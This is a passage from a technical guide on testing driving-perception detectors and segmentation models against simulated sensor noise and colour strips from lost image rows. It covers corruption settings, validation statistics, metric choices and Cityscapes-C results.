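*RAW-Adapter* uses this model, but its printed formulas need two corrections before reuse. They give n a mean of x, which would double the brightness of the frame. They also let q range over ±1/(2B), which is about 340 times too wide for 12 bits. Both look like mistakes in the text and may not be in the code used for the experiments.

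### The noise settings in the standard code

Many robustness tests edit finished frames with the Python package imagecorruptions. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) released it in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, with 15 distortions at five severity levels each. According to its page on PyPI, the Python package index, it extends earlier code by Dan Hendrycks to images of any size. The settings below come from YAMLE, a library with its own adapted copy of the Hendrycks code, and apply to images of at least 65 pixels. Testers should confirm them in the version they install.

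| Level | Gaussian: standard deviation, 0–1 scale (grey levels) | Shot: average count in a white pixel | Impulse: share of values replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 (20) | 60 | 3% |
| 2 | 0.12 (31) | 25 | 6% |
| 3 | 0.18 (46) | 12 | 9% |
| 4 | 0.26 (66) | 5 | 17% |
| 5 | 0.38 (97) | 3 | 27% |

Gaussian noise adds a random value of the same typical size to every colour value. On a real sensor, the closest equivalent is strong read noise. Even level 1 is severe, because its typical size of 20 grey levels is close to the 24 of the night pixel in the previous section before noise reduction. If Ceccarelli and Secci meant grey levels, their whole range lies below this mildest setting, so a detector could tolerate their noise and fail at level 1 without the two results conflicting.

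Shot noise simulates the random arrival of photons. The code multiplies each pixel value by the setting, draws a Poisson count with that product as its mean, and divides the count by the setting. At level 1, a white pixel behaves as if it had collected 60 electrons, and at level 5 only 3.

However, the code adds this noise after tone adjustment, which makes bright areas too noisy. At level 1, a white pixel gets noise of 33 grey levels and a mid-grey pixel gets 23. If a sensor collected 60 electrons in each white pixel and the camera then applied the 1/2.2 gamma curve, white and mid-grey pixels would both have noise of about 15 or 16 grey levels.

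Impulse noise sets random values to black or white. It resembles dead and hot pixels, but at an unrealistic density, since 3% of a two-megapixel sensor would be about 60,000 defective pixels. The code also treats the red, green and blue values of a pixel separately, so at level 5 it changes at least one value in 61% of pixels. It draws new positions for every frame, while defective pixels stay in the same place. Heavy data transmission errors are probably a better comparison.

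The package doesn't include row noise or colour strips, so testers must add those themselves. Michaelis and colleagues intended the 15 distortions for testing and warned against training on them, because the benchmark measures how a model copes with distortions it hasn't seen.

### Colour strips from lost rows

Zhang and colleagues simulate strips on the raw image by reproducing the fault itself. In the cameras they studied, the receiver drops a corrupted row and puts the next one in its place. Their procedure has four steps:

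1. Choose the rows to remove, avoiding adjacent pairs.
2. Delete them, starting from the bottom so that the remaining row numbers stay valid.
3. Fill the gap at the bottom of the frame, for example with the frame's own top rows, to imitate data arriving from the next frame.
4. Demosaic the result.

If a frame loses rows 100, 200, 600 and 700, the two strips cover rows 100 to 198 and rows 598 to 696 of the new frame. Everything below the second strip is four rows higher than before. If the frame loses an odd number of rows, the last strip continues to the bottom.

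The tester also has to adjust the labels. For each box, the tester subtracts the number of rows lost above the box's centre from the centre's vertical position, and the number lost inside the box from its height. This matters most for small objects low in the frame. If 20 rows disappear above a pedestrian 40 pixels tall, the pedestrian moves up by half their height. A perfect box around the pedestrian would then have an IoU of only 0.33 with the old label, and the test would count it as an error. For segmentation, the tester deletes the same rows from the label image.

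### Colour strips on finished frames

Liao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?*, needed strips on BDD100K frames, which have no raw version. Their method exchanges colour values instead of deleting rows. It treats the frame as a grid of 2×2 Bayer cells, with red (r) and green (g₁) in the upper row and green (g₂) and blue (b) in the lower row. Within the rows chosen for a strip:

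- in an even row, g₂ replaces r, and b replaces g₁;
- in an odd row, r replaces g₂, and g₁ replaces b.

In a real camera, the values for the odd row would come from the cell below. Liao and colleagues take them from the same cell because they assume that neighbouring pixels are similar. A demosaicing step then rebuilds the full colours.

For a plain red surface with the colour (200, 40, 40), the cell contains r = 200, g₁ = 40, g₂ = 40 and b = 40. After the exchange, the red position contains 40, the two green positions contain 40 and 200, and the blue position contains 40. Averaging the greens gives about (40, 120, 40), so the surface turns green. In general, a colour (R, G, B) becomes (G, (R + B)/2, G). A neutral grey doesn't change because its three values are equal.

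A real camera would colour the grey as well, because it loses the row before white balance, when the three values for grey are still unequal. *ILLRAW* shows how large the differences between channels are in raw images. With white balance gains of 2 for red and 1.6 for blue, a grey road that ends up at (120, 120, 120) starts as (60, 120, 75) in the raw image. After a lost row, the red and blue positions each contain 120, and the green positions average 67.5. White balance then changes these values to about (240, 68, 192), a strong pink.

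The calculations in this table are illustrative and do not come from Liao and colleagues. The calculations use the same gains throughout and leave out tone adjustment and colour correction.

| Surface | Original colour | Exchange on the finished frame | Row lost before white balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red car | (200, 40, 40) | (40, 120, 40) | (80, 63, 64) |
| Grey road | (120, 120, 120) | (120, 120, 120) | (240, 68, 192) |
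| Green leaves | (50, 100, 50) | (100, 50, 100) | (200, 28, 160) |

The two methods produce different colours on all three surfaces. The exchange turns the red car green, while the lost row turns it a dull, reddish grey. The largest difference is on the road, which a drivable-area model has to detect. The strips in Zhang and colleagues' real photographs look purple, which fits the last column better. Liao and colleagues' frames may therefore understate the effect of colour strips on road segmentation, but confirming that would require a direct comparison.

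A tester can reduce this error without a full raw conversion by reversing the tone curve, dividing red and blue by plausible gains, exchanging the values, and then reapplying the gains and the curve. The exchange also leaves every object in place, so the old labels still fit, but the frame lacks the upward shift and the small breaks in vertical edges that lost rows cause.

### Comparing simulated strips with real ones

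Both methods rely on the same real photographs. Zhang and colleagues displayed 100 images from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, on a monitor and photographed them with and without interference. They used three strengths of interference, averaging about 3, 6 and 15 strips. Because the displayed images were still, the clean and disturbed photographs show the same scene, which would not be possible on a street.

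The camera did not report which rows it had lost, so the researchers found them by subtracting the disturbed raw image from the clean one. The difference is large inside a strip and small elsewhere, which shows where each strip begins and ends. They then removed the same rows from the clean image and compared the result with the real disturbed image.

| Pair of images | SSIM, raw | SSIM, after demosaicing |
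|---|---|---|
| Two clean photographs | about 0.9 | 0.87 |
| Simulated and real strips | about 0.9 | 0.80 |
| Strips in random places and real strips | about 0.5 | 0.67 |

Deleting rows therefore reproduces a real disturbed frame well when the tester knows which rows to delete. But testers who add strips to a driving dataset invent their positions, and the comparison can't validate those frames. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't predict how many rows a given disturbance removes, or where. They also tested mainly one demosaicing method, without the noise reduction and compression of a full ISP.

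Liao and colleagues used the same 100 pictures to check their colour exchange. For each of the 300 disturbed photographs, they made a copy with the same number of strips in the same places. They give the three strengths as 1–6, 7–12 and 13–20 strips, but they also report an average of 6 for the middle strength, which can't be right if every image had at least 7. The driving frames follow the stated ranges, so their middle strength may be higher than the one in the realism check.

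Liao and colleagues then ran 12 kinds of detector, from YOLOv3 to transformer-based designs such as DETR, on the clean, real and simulated images and calculated how much accuracy each one lost. They used t-tests to compare the losses on real and simulated images at each distortion strength, for three versions of mean average precision. The nine p-values ranged from 0.373 to 0.950, far above the usual 0.05 threshold, and they concluded that the two kinds of image did not differ significantly.

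Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison for their row-deletion method with a Mann-Whitney test, which compares ranks instead of averages. Their p-values ranged from 0.094 to 0.767 for detection and from 0.137 to 0.369 for instance segmentation, which outlines each object separately. They describe the synthetic images as statistically indistinguishable from real ones.

### Why a high p-value does not show that two sets match

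The p-value from a t-test is the chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if there is no real difference. A high value can mean that the two sets match or that the test was too weak to detect a real gap.

With 12 detectors, a test comparing losses on real and simulated images can easily be too weak if it ignores that each detector was run on both. Suppose the losses on real images have a standard deviation of 10 points across detectors, and each detector loses about 3 points less on the simulated images. An ordinary t-test, which treats the two sets of losses as unrelated, gives a p-value of about 0.47. A paired t-test, which uses each detector's own difference, gives a p-value far below 0.001 if those differences have a standard deviation of 1 point. Liao and colleagues do not state which kind of t-test they used, and the Mann-Whitney test ignores pairing.

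An equivalence test reverses the starting assumption: the two sets differ by more than a stated margin unless the data show otherwise. It would require the following:

1. Choose the margin before looking at the results. It should be smaller than the effects that the simulated frames will measure. To compare distortions whose costs differ by 5 points of mAP50, a margin of 2 points might be reasonable.
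2. For each detector, subtract the loss on simulated images from the loss on real ones.
3. Calculate a 90% confidence interval for the average difference. This corresponds to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the margin.
4. Claim equivalence only if the whole interval lies inside the margin.

If 12 detectors have an average difference of 1 point with a standard deviation of 1.5, the interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.8, which is inside ±2, so the simulation passes. A paired t-test on the same numbers gives a p-value of about 0.04, which would count as significant. Both results are correct, because the simulation has a real error that is small enough to be acceptable for this purpose.

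The uncertainty estimate should also account for the choice of pictures, since all 12 detectors were tested on the same 100. A tester can repeatedly draw 100 pictures at random from the originals, allowing repeats and keeping each picture's real and simulated versions together, and recalculate every score for each draw. The spread of the results shows how much the conclusion depends on a few pictures.

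Even a successful equivalence test would apply only to the task and images it used. Liao and colleagues checked object detection on everyday photographs, but not drivable-area segmentation on roads, where the colour difference in greys matters most. A better check would use street scenes with large areas of road and score both tasks.

### Errors that spoil a test

Several common mistakes produce frames that look plausible but don't contain the intended distortion.

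- **Clipping.** After adding noise, software cuts values off at 0 and 255. With Gaussian noise at level 5, black pixels can only become brighter, and their average rises to about 39. White pixels fall to about 216. The test then measures lost contrast as well as noise. Cameras usually store black in the raw image as a number above zero, so noise can go below it. A raw simulation should keep that offset while it adds the noise.
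- **Integer wrap-around.** An 8-bit number can't exceed 255. If a program adds 20 to a pixel at 250 without converting it first, the result is 14, and a bright pixel turns nearly black. The standard code avoids this by working with decimal numbers and clipping at the end. But imagecorruptions always returns 8-bit integers, as the documentation of imgaug, another image-editing library, notes. A tester who adds row noise to its output has to convert the frame to decimals again.
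- **Noise on frames that are already noisy.** Independent noise adds by variance. If a night frame already has noise of 10 grey levels, adding 5 gives a total of 11.2. The same setting on a daytime frame with noise of 1 gives 5.1. The setting is the same but the total noise isn't, so testers should measure the original noise in flat areas and report both figures. At strong settings the difference nearly disappears: adding 20 gives 22.4 and 20.0.
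- **Severity without a scale.** "Noise of 0.08" could mean a standard deviation of 20 grey levels or, if 0.08 is the variance, one of 72. Strip counts are ambiguous too. In a frame of 720 rows, six strips could cover 120 rows or 600, depending on their height. Liao and colleagues give the number of strips in their driving frames but not the height.
- **Noise added after resizing.** Many networks shrink the frame before they process it. A camera's noise shrinks with the picture, but noise added to the smaller frame stays at full strength. Testers should add it at the sensor's resolution and let the usual resizing follow. Pais and colleagues cut their large photographs into pieces instead of shrinking them, partly because shrinking distorts the noise.

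Measuring a few finished frames catches most of these errors. In a flat grey patch, the average should not change, and the standard deviation should match the intended setting. A frame distorted at severity zero should be identical to the original, and the model should score exactly the same on both.

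## Choosing metrics that show the loss

A test produces one score on clean images and one for each distortion at each severity level. Six distortions at five levels give 31 scores per model, which testers usually reduce to one or two. The choice of summary can change which of two models looks more robust, and some kinds of damage barely affect AP or mIoU.

### Formulas for the loss

Let P_clean be the score on clean frames and P_c,s the score under distortion c at severity level s. Two basic measures compare them:

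- absolute loss = P_clean − P_c,s
- relative loss = (P_clean − P_c,s) / P_clean

Michaelis and colleagues summarise a whole test with the mean performance under corruption (mPC) and the relative performance under corruption (rPC). With N_c distortions and N_s levels, these are:

- mPC = (1/N_c) Σ_c (1/N_s) Σ_s P_c,s
- rPC = mPC / P_clean

The average relative loss is 1 − rPC, so a report needs only one of the two.

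Kamann and Rother (2019), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, compare each model with a reference model instead. They define degradation as D = 1 − mIoU, with mIoU between 0 and 1, and calculate two scores for each distortion:

- corruption degradation: CD_c = Σ_s D_c,s (model) / Σ_s D_c,s (reference)
- relative corruption degradation: rCD_c = Σ_s (D_c,s − D_clean) (model) / Σ_s (D_c,s − D_clean) (reference)

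Values below 100% mean that the model did better than the reference. The brackets in the second formula show that D_clean is subtracted at every level. The printed version could also mean subtracting it only once, but the published values don't fit that reading.

The invented mIoU scores below, in percent, show how these measures can disagree. Model R is the reference.

| Model | Clean | Noise, mild | Noise, severe | Strips, mild | Strips, severe |
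|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 60 | 30 | 72 | 60 |
| B | 70 | 58 | 38 | 62 | 52 |
| R | 65 | 45 | 25 | 55 | 45 |

Model A averages 45 under noise and 66 under colour strips, so its mPC is 55.5 and its rPC is 55.5 / 80 = 69%. For noise, its CD is (0.40 + 0.70) / (0.55 + 0.75) = 85%. Its clean degradation is 0.20 and the reference's is 0.35, so its rCD for noise is (0.20 + 0.50) / (0.20 + 0.40) = 117%. The same steps for strips and for model B give these results, with CD and rCD averaged over the two distortions:

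| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| mPC | 55.5 | 52.5 | A |
| Mean CD | 76% | 83% | A |
| Mean absolute loss, in points | 24.5 | 17.5 | B |
| rPC | 69% | 75% | B |
| Mean rCD | 105% | 80% | B |
| Lowest score at the severe level | 30 | 38 | B |

Model A keeps a higher average score, but model B loses less. Absolute and relative loss can also rank the models differently. Under strips alone, A loses 14 points and B loses 13, but A loses a smaller share of its clean score (17.5% versus 18.6%).

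Similar reversals occur in real results. On the Cityscapes street scenes, Michaelis and colleagues found that the detector Mask R-CNN had a higher clean AP than Faster R-CNN (37.5 against 36.4) but a lower mPC (11.7 against 12.2). Kamann and Rother compared the segmentation models PSPNet and ICNet under their own noise model, which makes dark pixels noisier than bright ones. PSPNet scored 32.4% and ICNet 29.7%, so PSPNet's CD against ICNet is 96%. But PSPNet had fallen from a clean score of 78.8% and ICNet from 65.9%, so PSPNet's rCD is 128%.

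When choosing a model for a vehicle, the score under distortion should usually come first, because the vehicle has to rely on that accuracy when its images are distorted. A model that scores 10% on both clean and distorted frames has a perfect rPC but is too inaccurate to use. Michaelis and colleagues also rank models by mPC and use rPC to explain the ranking. Relative loss is more useful for comparing conditions that start from different clean scores.

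### What the reference and the list of distortions change

For a single distortion, CD ranks models by average mIoU, and rCD ranks them by average absolute loss. The reference affects the ranking only when a tester averages over several distortions, because it determines the weight of each one. Model R loses 30 points to noise and 15 to strips, so in the mean rCD a point lost to strips counts twice as much as a point lost to noise.

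rCD is almost meaningless when the reference model loses hardly any accuracy. Under a realistic lens blur, the mIoU of the reference, ICNet, fell by only 0.7 points, from 65.9% to 65.2%, so DilatedNet's loss of 7.5 points gave it an rCD of 1,118%. For the same reason, Kamann and Rother left this blur out of their averages for the main group of models. They used MobileNet-V2 as the reference for that group and ICNet for the others, so CD values from the two groups are not comparable.

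The choice of distortions affects mPC in a similar way. Model B does better than A under noise, averaging 48 against 45. If the test had four kinds of noise with those same scores and one kind of strip, B would have the higher mPC, 49.8 to 49.2. A tester can avoid much of this problem by reporting each distortion separately and treating mPC as a supplement.

*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a benchmark of 76 segmentation models and 61 detectors, reports each model's lowest score over all distortions at a given severity level. This score doesn't depend on how many similar distortions are on the list, but one unrealistically strong distortion can determine it for every model. Averaging over the distortions instead gave the same main findings.

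The same severity level isn't equally strong across noise types either. On Cityscapes, Kamann and Rother measured an average signal-to-noise ratio of 13.2 for Gaussian noise at level 1 and 14.4 for their own noise at level 3, so their noise at level 3 was slightly milder than Gaussian noise at level 1. Because noise reduced the scores so much, they also averaged noise results over only the first three levels, and those averages can't be compared with an mPC over five levels.

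Distortions matched by an image statistic can still affect a detector very differently. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) tested person detectors on drone images for search and rescue. At the strongest level, simulated smoke and dust left nearly the same image contrast, but one detector found 39% of people in the smoke and 6% in the dust.

### AP can stay the same while detections disappear

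AP depends only on the order of the confidence scores. Suppose a test set has ten cars. A detector finds eight of them, with scores of 0.96, 0.94, 0.90, 0.86, 0.80, 0.74, 0.66 and 0.58, and draws one false box with a score of 0.62. Its AP is 0.79, and its recall at a threshold of 0.5 is 0.8.

If a distortion halves every score, the order of the boxes doesn't change, so AP is still 0.79. But the highest score is now 0.48, so a vehicle that ignores boxes below 0.5 detects no cars. If scores drop by 30% instead, six cars stay above the threshold and recall is 0.6, with the same AP.

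AP stays the same only if the confidence scores keep their order across the whole test set. If the distortion lowered scores in half of the frames, correct boxes from those frames could rank below false boxes from the others, and AP would drop. AP is therefore particularly insensitive to distortion that affects every frame equally, as noise does in many tests.

The remedy is to report recall at the threshold the vehicle would use and the number of false alarms per frame. Vinaykumar and Kamasani chose each detector's threshold on clean validation images by maximising F1, a score that balances precision and recall. They kept that threshold for every distortion because an operator can't retune a detector mid-mission. A fixed threshold can also exaggerate a failure, so they reported mAP50 beside each main result.

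Each model needs its own threshold. In *TRUE-Colon* (2026), a study of polyp detection in medical images, the detector RT-DETR had a recall of 0.72 and a precision of 0.40 at a shared threshold of 0.2. At its own threshold, its recall was 0.65 and its precision was 0.58. *TRUE-Colon* also advises against fitting thresholds to the test images, because doing so makes the results look better than they would be in use.

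In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) set the threshold of an unmodified YOLOv8x detector on clear daytime frames from BDD100K so that it would miss at most 20% of objects. With the same threshold, it missed 28% to 36% at night. Separate thresholds for night brought the misses back to 20%, but with 43 to 117 false alarms per image. Like other comparisons of day and night, these figures don't isolate the effect of sensor noise, but they show why recall is incomplete without a false-alarm count.

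Lowering the threshold helps only if the detector still draws a box around the object. To check this, a tester can record, for each real object, the highest score of any box that overlaps it sufficiently, or 0 if there is no such box. *ContextShift* (2026) used this method to study unusual backgrounds. Most of the lost objects fell straight to 0, while the objects still detected kept nearly the same high scores. Noise could instead reduce many objects' scores from, for example, 0.7 to 0.4, and a lower threshold would then recover them.

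Comparing AP and recall quickly indicates which of these has happened. If recall falls and AP barely changes, the confidence scores have probably dropped together. If both collapse, a new threshold is unlikely to help. Vinaykumar and Kamasani darkened images by about 4.5 stops, which leaves about a twentieth of the light, and added photon and read noise. Recall fell to zero for all three detectors on both datasets, and mAP50 also collapsed.

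### IoU does not show where the errors are

Suppose the true road covers 300,000 pixels. One model marks all of it plus 40,000 pixels of the oncoming lane, so its IoU is 300,000 / 340,000 = 0.88. Another model marks nothing outside the road but misses 36,000 pixels scattered along the road's edges, so its IoU is 264,000 / 300,000 = 0.88. The scores are equal, although the first error could lead a vehicle toward oncoming traffic and the second makes the road look slightly narrower.

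Precision and recall distinguish these two cases with no extra work. The first model has a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 1, and the second has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.88. But the first model's precision would also be 0.88 if its 40,000 false pixels lay along a grass verge. A tester who has lane labels should therefore also report the share of the oncoming lane that the model marks as drivable. If that lane covers 60,000 pixels, the share here is 67%.

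Boundary measures compare outlines instead of areas. A common one, the boundary F-score, works as follows:

1. Extract the outline of the predicted region and of the true region.
2. Choose a tolerance, such as 10 pixels.
3. Calculate precision, the share of the predicted outline that lies within the tolerance of the true one.
4. Calculate recall, the share of the true outline that lies within the tolerance of the predicted one.
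5. Combine them: F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The tolerance can reverse the result. In a simplified example, the road is a rectangle 600 pixels wide and 500 high. The added part of the oncoming lane is a strip 80 pixels wide along one side. Losing 36,000 pixels evenly around the edge moves the whole outline inward by about 17 pixels.

| Error | IoU | Boundary F-score, 10 pixels | Boundary F-score, 20 pixels |
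|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the oncoming lane added | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Edges lost | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.99 |

With a tolerance of 10 pixels, the boundary score is far worse for the less dangerous error. Boundary scores show ragged or shifted edges well, and noise and colour strips may well produce these, but the scores don't measure how dangerous an error is. A report should give results for at least two tolerances and state the image size.

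An mIoU that includes the background as a class can also stay well above 0 when the model finds nothing. In a frame of 1,280 × 720 pixels with the same road area, a model that marks no road gets an IoU of 0 for the road and 0.67 for the background, which gives an mIoU of 0.34. By comparison, a detector that finds nothing has an mAP50 of 0.

This makes losses in detection and segmentation hard to compare. Liao and colleagues tested HybridNets, a network that performs both tasks, on city streets with simulated colour strips. Its mAP50 fell from 0.775 in the undistorted group to 0.305 in the severe group, and its drivable-area mIoU fell from 0.897 to 0.789. These are relative losses of 61% and 12%, but they don't establish that drivable-area segmentation is five times as robust as detection. The groups contained different frames, but with about 1,500 frames in each, that is unlikely to explain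 such a large drop in mAP50.

For detection, stricter IoU thresholds show whether the boxes still fit. Liao and colleagues report only mAP50 for each driving condition, so those results might not show a looser fit. Adding AP at an IoU threshold of 0.75 would help, though that score also falls when the detector misses more objects. To separate looser boxes from missed objects, Vinaykumar and Kamasani took only the people a detector found in both the clean and the distorted image and measured the IoU between the two boxes. Most of these boxes stayed on the person, so the main problem was missed detections.

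### What averages hide

A mean over classes gives each class equal weight, whatever it contains. In this invented example, nearly all of the loss falls on people.

| Class | Clean AP50 | Distorted AP50 |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Truck | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Bus | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Traffic light | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Person | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| Mean | 0.66 | 0.60 |

The mean score across classes falls by 9%, while the score for people falls by 43%. A distortion that lowered every class's score by 0.06 would produce the same mean.

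Results for one class can still hide lost distant objects. Suppose a test has 80 nearby pedestrians and 20 distant ones. On clean frames, the detector finds 76 of the nearby and 14 of the distant pedestrians, for an overall recall of 90%. Under noise, it finds 75 and 5. Overall recall falls only to 80%, but recall for distant pedestrians falls from 70% to 25%.

If the dataset has no distance labels, the height of a person's ground-truth box is a usable substitute for distance. An object of height H at distance Z appears about f × H / Z pixels tall, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. With f = 1,000, a person 1.7 metres tall appears about 85 pixels tall at 20 metres and 34 pixels tall at 50 metres. Children and partly hidden people will seem farther away than they are. Testers can also use the size groups of the COCO benchmark, which counts objects under 32 × 32 pixels in area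 as small and those over 96 × 96 as large. An object's size group depends on the image resolution, so results for "small" objects need to include the frame size.

A fixed confidence threshold may be especially likely to discard small objects. *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture* (2026) found that confidence depends on object size in detectors that look for objects named in a text prompt. If small objects start with lower scores, the same drop in confidence will push them below the threshold first. The study also tested a correction for this bias, which placed more small objects among the highest-scoring boxes but lowered AP over all sizes from 0.500 to 0.476 because it also promoted false boxes. A tester who looked only at AP would have rejected the correction without seeing that it helped with small objects.

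Splitting the results too finely also makes the scores unreliable. In *Multi-Granularity 3D Kidney Lesion Characterization from CT Volumes* (2026), AP for classes with five or fewer real objects had standard errors above 0.10, and swapping two boxes in the ranking could change AP by more than 0.2. A group such as "cyclists on rainy nights" could easily be that small in a driving test. Testers should therefore report the number of real objects behind each result and merge groups too small to support a conclusion.

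Averaging over severity levels can hide a sudden failure. Model A from the first example scores 60 under mild noise and 30 under severe noise, for a mean of 45, the same mean as a model that scores 46 and 44. A graph of the score at each level shows the difference and roughly where the model stops being usable.

### Whether confidence still means anything

A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that about 80% of boxes with a score of 0.8 are correct. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of detection under changed conditions, warns that calibration often breaks when the images change and that the calibration error can vary by object class and size.

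Calibration matters because a vehicle may weigh the risk of missing an object against the risk of a false alarm. Taylor and colleagues express this trade-off with one number, λ, the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one missed object. If a false alarm has a penalty of 1 and a missed object has a penalty of λ, then for a box that is real with probability p, the expected penalty is λp for discarding it and 1 − p for keeping it. The vehicle should therefore keep the box when p is at least 1 / (1 + λ), which is 0.1 for λ = 9. If noise makes the detector's probabilities wrong, this rule will discard real objects or keep too many false ones.

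The usual measure is the detection expected calibration error (D-ECE), which *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) extends to include the position and size of boxes. In the simple version, the tester sorts boxes into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its precision:

D-ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) × |precision_m − confidence_m|

Here n_m is the number of boxes in bin m, and n is the total. Suppose a detector returns 100 boxes in one bin with an average confidence of 0.9 and 100 in another with an average of 0.5. If 90 of the first group and 50 of the second are correct, D-ECE is 0. If noise doesn't change the scores but reduces the correct boxes to 70 and 40, D-ECE rises to 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15.

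Calibration errors of opposite sign can cancel within a bin. For example, a bin might hold 50 small boxes and 50 large ones, all with a confidence of 0.7, where 50% of the small boxes and 90% of the large ones are right. The bin is 70% right overall, so its measured error is zero, but separate bins for each size show an error of 0.2 in both groups. The full version of this method in the 2020 paper uses five bins for each of five quantities, or 3,125 bins in total, so it needs a very large number of boxes. Two or three size groups are more practical for most tests.

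D-ECE also ignores objects the detector missed. If noise leaves a detector with ten boxes at a confidence of 0.9, and nine are correct, its D-ECE is 0 even if the frames contained 500 cars. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) lists this among the weaknesses that Kuzucu and colleagues identified in the common pairing of D-ECE with AP. The others are sensitivity to the threshold and the use of different sets of boxes for the two scores. A sound test calculates calibration and recall on the same boxes at the same threshold.

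Two variations address parts of the problem. *Towards Building Self Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) introduced a localisation-aware error, which requires confidence to reflect both how well a box fits and whether its class is right. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026), which tests 3D detectors on clean and distorted driving data, averages its results over 12 thresholds from 0.05 to 0.60. Averaging reduces the effect of any one arbitrary threshold but is less informative about a vehicle that uses only one.

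Segmentation models also give each pixel a confidence, and the same comparison applies. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) tested ways of correcting these confidences on Cityscapes images with Gaussian noise, blur, brightness changes, compression and fog. Combining several models did not reliably fix calibration on distorted images. Under strong distortion, corrections that could change a pixel's predicted class sometimes caused large drops in segmentation accuracy. Segmentation results therefore need to include both calibration and accuracy.

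Each of these recent studies covers only part of what is needed to test perception for driving. The calibration work on Cityscapes includes noise but not person detection. The colour-strip results on BDD100K include detection and road segmentation, but with only one summary score for each.

### Stability from frame to frame

Average recall doesn't show how misses are distributed over time. Suppose a pedestrian is visible for 30 frames, or one second, and two detectors each find the person in 15 of them. One detector finds the person in every other frame, while the other misses the first 15 frames. Both have a recall of 0.5, but the second detector misses the pedestrian for half a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres.

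The alternating detector isn't necessarily safer. Many systems pass boxes to a tracker, which links them over time. The tracker may ignore an object until it has appeared in several consecutive frames, and if it requires three, it will never accept the alternating detections. The longest run of missed frames for each object and how often the detector switches between finding and missing it capture both problems. Both metrics should be calculated at the fixed operating threshold, because a small change in confidence can cause a switch.

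A simpler test for datasets of single frames is to add ten different random draws of noise to the same frame and count how often the detector finds each object. Detection is stable for an object found in all ten copies and depends on chance for one found in five. The method suits noise that changes between frames, but not dead pixels or fixed column noise. It also leaves out motion, so it can't replace a test on video.

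The same method works for segmentation, with IoU calculated between two predictions instead of between a prediction and the truth. If two noise draws each remove 36,000 pixels from the 300,000-pixel road, but in different places, each prediction has an IoU of 0.88 with the true road. Their IoU with each other is 228,000 / 300,000 = 0.76. On real video, the tester first has to shift the earlier prediction to account for movement, and errors in that step will look like instability. The tester also has to report accuracy alongside stability, because a model that misses the same pedestrian in every frame still counts as stable.

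### A minimum reporting table

The entries below apply to each distortion separately. Vinaykumar and Kamasani estimated uncertainty by randomly resampling the test images 1,000 times. For video, the tester should resample whole clips, because neighbouring frames are too similar to be independent.

| What to report | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Clean score, and the score at every severity level | How accurate is the model at each strength of distortion? |
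| Absolute and relative loss | How much accuracy did the distortion cost, in points and as a share of the clean score? |
| mPC and the lowest score, with the list of distortions | How does the model do on average, and in the worst case? |
| Recall and false alarms per frame, at a threshold set on clean frames | How many objects would the vehicle miss or imagine in use? |
| AP at IoU thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75, and box overlap between clean and distorted frames | Do the boxes still fit the objects? |
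| Recall by class, and by size or distance, with object counts | Which objects disappear? |
| Road precision and recall, and the share of the oncoming lane marked drivable | Is the predicted road too large or too small, and where? |
| Boundary F-score at two tolerances | How far have the edges moved? |
| Calibration error, on the same boxes or pixels as the accuracy score | Does a confidence of 0.8 still mean 80% correct? |
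| Longest run of misses and number of switches per object | Does the vehicle lose sight of an object, and for how long? |
| 95% interval for each main loss | Could the choice of test frames explain the difference? |

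## How much object detectors lose

Most detection results for noise derive from Cityscapes-C, which Michaelis and colleagues released in 2019. It applies their 15 distortions, at all five severity levels, to the Cityscapes validation images. They scored detectors by AP averaged over the ten IoU thresholds. Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector that proposes regions and then classifies them, kept 33% of its clean score (an mPC of 12.2 against 36.4). On the everyday photographs of COCO, it kept 50%. Michaelis and colleagues note that Cityscapes contains many small objects, which may explain the difference.

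### Noise on Cityscapes-C

The mPC of 12.2 combines results for noise, blur, weather and compression. Michaelis and colleagues published the results for each noise type only as graphs, but *Object-Aware Domain Generalization for Object Detection* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2023) reports numerical scores for a Faster R-CNN of the same basic design. Each score below is averaged over the five levels.

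| Distortion | AP | Share of clean score kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2 | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.5 | 1% |
| Shot noise | 1.1 | 3% |
| Impulse noise | 1.1 | 3% |
| JPEG compression | 15.1 | 36% |
| Defocus blur | 17.2 | 41% |
| Fog | 29.8 | 71% |

The three noise types average 0.9, compared with 19.0 for the other twelve distortions. Of those twelve, only snow and zoom blur, at about 2 each, are close to the noise average.

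These averages also limit the detector's possible score at the mildest level. An average AP of 0.5 over five levels means that the five scores add up to less than 3, even allowing for rounding. AP at level 1 was therefore below 3, so the detector had already lost at least 93% of its clean score. With the usual settings, level 1 of Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 20 grey levels, so Cityscapes-C can't show where between 0 and 20 this detector starts to fail. Tests with weaker noise, at standard deviations such as 2, 5, 10 and 15, would help locate that point.

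The training method makes a large difference to these scores. Lee and colleagues kept the detector's basic design but trained it with their own method, which mixes altered copies of the images into the training data. Its AP rose to 8.2 for Gaussian noise, 10.6 for shot noise and 8.4 for impulse noise. Its clean score was 43.4, so it still lost at least three quarters of its AP under each noise type.

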